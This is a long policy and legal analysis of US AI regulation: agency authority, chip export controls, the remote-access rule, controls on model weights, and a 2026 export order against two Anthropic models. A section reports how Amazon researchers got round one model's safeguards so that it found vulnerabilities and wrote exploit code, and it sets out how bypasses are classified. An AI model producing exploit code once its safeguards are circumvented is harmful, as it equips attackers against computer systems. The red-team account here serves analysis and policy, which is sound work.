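Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the EPA had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push power companies from coal towards other sources of electricity. The Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency so much power over the energy market.

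If the Commerce Department tried to license training runs under the Defense Production Act's power to allocate materials, it would have to persuade a judge that the 1950 act clearly allows officials to restrain an industry. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that neither licensing nor research classification is workable under existing powers. Requiring five companies to send an occasional report would involve a much smaller claim of authority and might survive. The government would also have a better chance where national security is involved, as the D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon suggests.

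New statutes will have gaps too. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "was trained" leaves unclear whether the Secretary could suspend an unfinished training run. If the Act became law with that wording, a judge would decide the question and would not have to defer to the Secretary's interpretation.

Rules also take a long time to issue. White House review of a major rule can last 90 days before the public comments and another 90 afterwards. With a 60-day comment period, the process can take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Separate approval for collecting information from companies can take more than six months. Agencies can skip public comment in an emergency, or for military and foreign affairs, but courts interpret the emergency exception narrowly. Congress could write an exemption into the statute, and probably should for a technology that changes this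 quickly.

### A ban on publishing one training method

Suppose a university team finds a method that cuts the compute needed to train a frontier model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. About 1,000 H100 chips could then train one in a month. Tests suggest that the resulting models are good at designing pathogens. Congress bars anyone from publishing the method without the Commerce Department's permission, and the team sues.

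The team's paper is speech, and its source code probably is too. Because the law applies on the basis of what the paper explains, the law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling aim. The team would argue that Congress could have restricted the use of the method in large training runs while leaving scientists free to discuss it. The government would answer that American law cannot easily stop a foreign laboratory from using a published method.

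Because the law requires permission in advance, it is also a prior restraint. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A reader would still have to obtain the chips, train a model and misuse it, and a foreign team might find the same method within months. Judge Warren might have accepted the loss of that lead time as sufficient harm. Most judges would probably want evidence linking publication much more closely to mass deaths, such as a test in which a model trained this way designed a working pathogen.

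The law would also need the Freedman safeguards. If the Commerce Department had imposed the ban under the Defense Production Act instead of a new statute, a judge could strike it down without deciding the First Amendment question.

Due process requires that people be able to tell what a law forbids, but a statute that described a forbidden method precisely would publish it. Congress could define a broad category and let officials notify researchers privately, but this would give officials the kind of discretion that the judges in Bernstein objected to. Congress could also punish publication afterwards instead of requiring permission first. That would avoid the rule against prior restraint but not strict scrutiny, and prosecutors might have to reveal more of the method at trial.

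The university could ask for compensation if it had planned to sell the method. If someone abroad posted the same idea, the method would have little commercial value left and the government would have little reason to continue the case, as happened with *The Progressive*.

A ban on using the method in large training runs would be much easier to defend, because it would regulate conduct without restricting publication of the paper. The ban would bind every laboratory in the United States, but laboratories in other countries could still read the paper.

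## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

A foreign laboratory that reads a paper on a new training method still needs chips to use it, and American law covers nearly all the best ones, even those made in Taiwan. By restricting who may buy or rent those chips, the US government can limit research in countries where it has no other authority. The restrictions mainly affect large training runs. They do little to limit small experiments and nothing to limit American developers working in the United States.

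### How a chip control works

A company that wants to sell servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to a data centre abroad first classifies the goods. BIS lists advanced chips under the code 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

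The strictest category starts at 4,800 TPP, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). A chip with as little as 1,600 TPP also falls into it if its "performance density", TPP divided by the chip's area, is at least 5.92. BIS added this second test because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip.

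The seller then checks the destination and the buyer. A licence is needed for any shipment to China, and for any shipment to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if its data centre is in Norway. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that second requirement to November 2023. Officials review licence applications either under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse by default, or under "case-by-case review", which means they weigh each application individually.

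The foreign direct product rule lets BIS apply the same tests to chips shipped from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended this reach to chipmaking machines. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* reports that the new rules covered foreign machines containing any American chip, and that BIS told exporters to presume that all foreign machines contain one. BIS also began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

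Enforcement depends heavily on the seller. A seller breaks the law by shipping with "knowledge" that the buyer or use is forbidden, which includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS can put an offender on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

Enforcement can be slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026. Ten days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, through "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges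 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied any knowing violation by Nvidia and said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips. BIS is unlikely to track chips through three layers of customers with paperwork alone if the largest seller cannot do so.

### From the first controls to the H200

A year after the first controls of October 2022, BIS introduced the tests described above and extended the rules to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes tiers of countries, with 18 favoured ones at the top and fixed allocations of computing power for others. A customer could still receive up to 26.9 million TPP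 a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also controlled some model weights. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Meanwhile the administration loosened the controls on China itself. On January 15, 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, barely does. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company ships for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch.

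The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the government cleared the H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue. By May 11, officials had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### The remote access rule

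Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers of AI chips as demand in China fell and nearby data centres served Chinese customers.

BIS responded with a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

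Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China, Macau or any of the 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The limit applies to the combined computing power supplied to all such companies, so ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed it. There are no licence exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

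An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" as one if they share work and resources as a single system, even if the link is only digital. A seller may also need a licence if the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

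The exporter must investigate the data centre's customers and obtain the data centre's own screening records, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator needs a licence before it begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The deadline applies to data centres that supply "significant" computing power. The rule does not define "significant" for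 this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP.

The one notable exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

Sending the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high, now also requires a licence, whatever their use. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made at foreign factories.

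But The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips in Virginia have not left the country, so a Chinese company could rent thousands of them without an export licence from BIS.

### What 12 million TPP can train

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. OpenAI alone was using more than two thousand times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The time that a cluster at the limit would need for a large training run follows from the definition of TPP:

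time in seconds = (operations × bit length) ÷ (TPP × 10¹² × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. With 10²⁶ operations, 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, training would take (10²⁶ × 16) ÷ (1.2 × 10⁷ × 10¹² × 0.4), or about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, which is 10.6 years. A model the size of GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would take about two years. The table gives the time to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations with today's methods.

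| Computing power and method | Time |
|---|---|
| 758 H100s, 16-bit numbers | 10.6 years |
| 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, 16-bit numbers | 10.6 years |
| Same TPP, 8-bit numbers | 5.3 years |
| Same TPP, 16-bit numbers, methods one year better | 9 weeks to 3.5 years |
| Twenty sites just below the limit, secretly combined | 6 months |

Because the limit is on total performance, newer chips make almost no difference to it, and it will stay useful for longer than a limit on the number of chips. A B200 rates 36,000 TPP, so a data centre reaches the limit with fewer of them. Using lower-precision numbers does matter, because halving the bit length doubles the operations that a cluster can do within the same TPP, provided the model still learns properly.

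Better training methods can weaken the limit faster than anything else. The range in the table reflects the yearly improvement that Barnett cites, a factor of 3 to 60. At the fast rate, the limit would soon no longer stop most companies from training a model as good as today's frontier models, though the frontier would also have advanced.

Running several sites as one system without a licence is illegal, but it would be difficult to detect because each of the twenty operators would see only a customer with 757 chips and an ordinary contract. Training across distant sites is also slower, so a company that tries it would probably need more than six months. If the company uses the sites separately for unconnected experiments, they might not count as linked.

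The rule also does least to restrict research that relies on small experiments. One cluster at the limit can finish an experiment of 10²² operations in about nine hours, or roughly 950 a year. A Chinese laboratory could use such a cluster to look for more efficient training methods without its data centre needing a licence. It could also run existing models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

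### Whether renting is exporting

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these from the data centre, and BIS used to advise that the service fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control such services but has not become law. A company that challenged the new rule would argue that BIS has used a regulation to take a power it had asked Congress to grant.

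BIS can answer that it controls the chips rather than the service. Export law has long considered how a buyer will use a product, as with missile parts, and the licence requirement applies when someone ships the hardware. This answer is strong for new shipments but less convincing for chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024. BIS treats a change in their use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same rack and keep the same owner.

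BIS also maintains that some of this business was already illegal. It reads the October 2023 rule as covering any export of chips to a data centre where a Chinese company would use more than half the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable, with good reason. In May 2025 BIS had treated training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, which is much less than a general ban.

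After Loper Bright, a judge who heard such a case would not have to accept BIS's reading of the statute. The national security context would help the government, but the Commerce Department's earlier advice would count against it. Congress could remove the doubt with a clear statute, and the defence bill may contain one.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Estimates of China's share of computing power depend on which chips they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million.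 Smuggling and renting probably explain most of the difference between 5% and 14%.

The evidence of smuggling is unusually concrete for an illegal trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents in indictments and news investigations alone, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

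The smuggling figures suggest that the controls are being evaded but also, as supporters can point out, that they still hold Chinese companies back. These companies would have little reason to pay smugglers, or to rent chips in Malaysia, if they could get equally good ones at home. TIME likewise identifies chips as the bottleneck in China's AI development, since China has plenty of electricity.

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that China cannot soon replace American chips. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Huawei's newest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Feith cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

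Opponents of the controls point to the growth of Chinese chipmakers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The author believes the controls gave Chinese suppliers both a motive and a market. He compares them with the limits on satellite exports that he voted for in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. Huang similarly argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips.

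The two sets of figures are roughly consistent. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips in 2026. If each has one-seventh of the computing power of a leading Nvidia chip, which is within Feith's range, together they equal about 163,000 leading Nvidia chips, close to the top of IFP's estimate. So Huawei can nearly double its sales and still produce computing power equal to only about 2% of American output.

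The substitution argument is weak for the next few years, because Huawei has more demand than it can meet. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Any extra chips Nvidia sold to China in that period would mostly add to Huawei's rather than replace them. The argument is stronger over ten years, because guaranteed customers pay for Huawei's research and programmers who have learned its software may not want to switch back. We can't tell from 2026 export figures how fast that will happen.

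Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months on average, despite the gap in compute. On the IFP estimate discussed earlier, the American lead grows by about three months each time the ratio of American to Chinese compute doubles. If the controls have halved the compute that China would otherwise have, they have added roughly three months to the lead. If all 880,000 licensed chips had arrived, and each was worth about one H100, China's supply would have grown by nearly a third and the lead would have shrunk by a little over a month. These figures are rough, but they suggest that even a large chip sale changes the lead by only weeks.

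### The bills in the defence act

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to include three export control bills in the annual defence act. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bills needed no further approval from congressional leaders. They are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment from allied countries. None of them was law on December 5. As of December 4, the final text of the defence act had not been published and neither chamber had voted on it. But Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law.

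The original OVERWATCH Act required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees 30 days before it approved certain chip exports, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, but a president who wanted the sale could usually save it by vetoing the resolution.

The newer version would ban some sales outright. Eastland reports that it would keep chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, out of China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. The H200 is from the previous generation, so a ban that starts at Blackwell would leave the January rule in place. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House helped add language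 to the bill that restricts remote access. If that language survives, it could give BIS the statutory authority that its November rule may lack.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on November 30, when it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its software for locating processors. Tracking could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip still in Malaysia, or what anybody was training on it.

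### Keeping a lead and preventing dangerous research

A government might restrict chips to stay ahead of a rival, or to stop research that would be dangerous whoever did it. American officials have openly pursued the first aim. Shortly before the 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* treats his speech as the basis for the controls. The January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, refers to American technological superiority. The December hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

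The details of the remote access rule fit this aim. Apart from an exemption for recommendation systems, the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, not on what it trains. The rule therefore requires a Malaysian data centre to get a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital group for medical research, but not to rent 100,000 to a reckless British developer.

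The Diffusion Rule came somewhat closer to the second aim. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as giving chips and models to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. A regulator could use such a bargain to make foreign research safer, but nobody ever enforced this one.

The two aims partly overlap. Fewer large training runs in China mean fewer developers who could build a dangerous model, and a longer lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind. Whether that lead makes anyone safer depends on how the companies use it. If they keep training stronger models just as fast, the controls mainly affect which country reaches a dangerous capability first.

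The aims can also conflict. A government worried only about dangerous research might offer China more chips in return for inspections of Chinese laboratories, a trade that a government intent on keeping its lead would refuse. A shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a strong reason to find training methods that need less computing power, and if they publish those methods, small groups everywhere can use them.

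BIS could use the new rule to promote safety without another act of Congress. It reviews data-centre licences case by case, so it could approve only those operators whose Chinese customers test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, though the rule does not require it to.

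## Export controls on models, knowledge and foreign researchers

BIS can also control transfers that involve no physical shipment, such as when a company emails model weights abroad or an engineer shares know-how with a foreign colleague. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. These powers can affect laboratories inside the United States more directly than chip controls do, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals. But the powers mostly don't cover published material, so a developer may need a licence to show its weights to a foreign employee but not to post them publicly.

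### Release to a foreign person

The EAR cover "technology", which Mondaq describes as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Sending technology abroad is an export. So is a "release" of it inside the United States to a foreign person, meaning anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or one of certain exempt refugees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats such a release, called a "deemed export", as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as an export to Canada.

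A release requires that the foreign person learn something. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. So if a foreign engineer has the password to a server storing model weights but has not opened any files, no release has occurred.

The rules also treat source code more strictly than object code, the version that a computer runs.

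| What the foreign person gets | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Probably a deemed export | Export |
| Unpublished source code | Deemed export | Export |
| Unpublished object code | Not a deemed export | Export |
| An engineer's know-how | Deemed export if it counts as technology | Export if it counts as technology |
| Answers from a hosted model | Disputed | Disputed |
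| Published weights, code or papers | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

The Commerce Control List has no entry for know-how for training language models, so a company can share most of it with most foreigners without a licence until BIS adds a restriction.

### What publication exempts

The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover information that its owner has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting a paper or a file of weights on an open website is normally enough.

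A second exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely. A supervisor at an American university needs no licence to discuss a new training method with a Chinese doctoral student who is helping to invent it, provided they intend to publish and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on doing so. If a sponsor can veto publication, the exemption does not apply and the university has to check what its foreign students may see. Frontier companies benefit less from this exemption than universities do, because they keep many of their best methods secret.

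The exemptions are perverse for dangerous knowledge, because people who keep it private face more restrictions than people who publish it. Congress and BIS exempted publication because a foreign adversary can read a published paper whether or not its author has a licence, and because the First Amendment makes it risky for officials to require licences for publication.

BIS generally does not control published material, but it has made exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for certain files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. A rule on published model weights could follow the gun rule, which covers files because of what a machine can do with them. Such a rule would affect far more people than the gun rule does, and it would raise the unsettled question of whether publishing weights is speech.

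### The one listed control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the control list for the first time, under the code 4E091. It covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule left out models whose developers had published the weights. BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open ones, since foreign buyers could download an open model that was at least as good.

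The control would therefore have weakened each time somebody published a stronger model. A developer could also have escaped it by publishing its own model's weights, though few companies would do so for that reason.

The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, so nobody had to comply with it. After BIS rescinded it in November 2026, the list had no entry for model weights. In August 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had suggested that the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Ten months after his remarks, the administration restricted two closed models by letter.

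### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the administration about the findings on Thursday.

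On Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two of its models. An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company at once, without the public comment that a regulation needs. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but those letters concerned particular buyers.

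Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, the order about foreigners led it to shut off both models for everyone, including American customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government never published the order in the Federal Register. The public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained a copy.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

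*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with the government's, as given by David Sacks. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export order as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did not deny a hacker in China any of the capabilities described in Amazon's report.

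Anthropic sorts bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass gets a model to do something probably harmless that the company had blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified the Amazon bypass as minor.

The comparison with other models is good evidence about the flaws that Amazon's researchers reported, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, since someone with more time might have used it to get more out of Fable. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although it says government testers at CAISI examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter did not explain how either model would help a foreign military, so it did little to support the more alarming account.

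The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Some observers therefore suspected that it was singling out Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order. Officials may instead have acted against Fable because it was the model they had been warned about. Because the order is unpublished, outsiders have little way to tell which explanation is right.

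### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

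The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. Mythos was still limited to approved American organisations in July.

Anthropic mentioned no formal conditions in its account, but it announced several changes along with the news. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It would also work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

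Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires the government to approve a model before its release, but for 18 days in June an export order had much the same effect.

Other developers had reason to pay attention. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when discussing the June review of frontier models. Mondaq reports that on June 26 another developer released its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

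### Was access to the model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Officials from several agencies must first identify such a technology, so a court would have wanted to know when they had done this for models like Fable.

The second provision lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the provision is an odd legal basis for an order that also covered a customer in Denmark.

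A bigger difficulty is that both provisions require an export. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and its users sent requests and received answers without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in the summer of 2026.

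Congress also seemed to think BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, so BIS's own opinions are better evidence against the order. Even if the bill became law, BIS might still have to place a model under export controls before it could regulate access to the model.

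Commerce's best reply is that a customer can use distillation to gain some of a model's ability without receiving its weights. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with object code, that the possibility of distillation should not be enough to count as a release. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

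The analogy is helpful but incomplete. Recovering source code is slow and inefficient, whereas distillation may be important in practice. By the IFP estimate discussed earlier, it roughly halves the American lead over China. Distillers also do not need to reconstruct the original weights, because they want the model's abilities. Still, the argument applies only to customers who send enormous numbers of requests, so it does not justify cutting off foreigners who want ordinary help, such as with a spreadsheet.

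A different theory treats each answer a model gives as the export. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be "technology" if it contained information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool, and the user plainly receives it. Lutnick's letter instead required a licence for the models themselves and identified no forbidden outputs.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get past any safeguards. Every model gave at least one answer that US arms-export rules would probably restrict. The tests were only a proof of concept, because the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

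If such answers are exports, the developer is probably the exporter, and it can face civil penalties even when a user has tricked the model. The developer often doesn't know the user's nationality, and an expert may need hours to decide whether a single answer contains controlled information. The developer also can't always rely on the exemption for published information, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published. Every large developer would then probably be violating the rules, and BIS could choose which to pursue.

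The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have been able to rely on the exemption for published software because Fable was widely available. This seems optimistic, since customers could pay to ask Fable questions but could not obtain the software or pass it on.

Commerce's other legal options were not much better. Entry 4E091 was still formally in the regulations in June, but it covered weights, which Anthropic was not sending to anyone. The sanctions law, IEEPA, can cover some cloud services, but its exemption for informational materials might have applied to Fable. For future cases, Mondaq suggests that BIS publish technical criteria for models of concern in its holding category for new items. Developers would then know in advance which models worried the government, though BIS would still need a convincing answer on remote access.

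### The lawsuit that ended too soon

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The American legal-technology company has employees in Canada and had built its platform around Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

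Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, and the case was dismissed without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

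The next challenger could also struggle to get an export order reviewed in court. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic lasted long enough for two courts to rule on it, but an export order that ends within three weeks may be over before a judge considers it. Congress has also exempted BIS's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that officials acted entirely outside their statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

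BIS's November rule on foreign data centres does not settle the question either. It would not have worked against Fable, because Anthropic can serve foreign customers from chips in the United States.

### What happens to a laboratory

The leading developers do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. According to Just Security, foreign employees make up a substantial portion of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. Deemed export rules cover only some immigrant researchers, because they exempt green card holders.

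A rule that keeps foreign persons away from a company's main model can disrupt most of its research teams, even if only a modest share of its researchers are foreign persons. Suppose the share is 30%, spread at random across teams of eight. The chance that a team has no foreign persons is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the rule would affect 94% of teams. If the share were 10%, the rule would still affect 57%. These shares are invented, and real teams are not random, but the example shows why a company can't easily move its foreign staff to other work.

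A laboratory facing such a rule could apply for licences for its foreign researchers, but this takes time and may fail for Chinese citizens. It could also adopt a technology control plan, under which it would log who uses its internal models, screen staff, restrict access to files and buildings, and train and audit employees. Universities and defence contractors already work this way, and according to Just Security, AI companies could do so without excluding foreign talent.

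That is plausible when the secret is a set of files that few people need, but harder when the controlled item is the model that writes most of the company's code. A researcher who is not allowed to use the model loses her main tool, and her colleagues may have to limit what they tell her about it.

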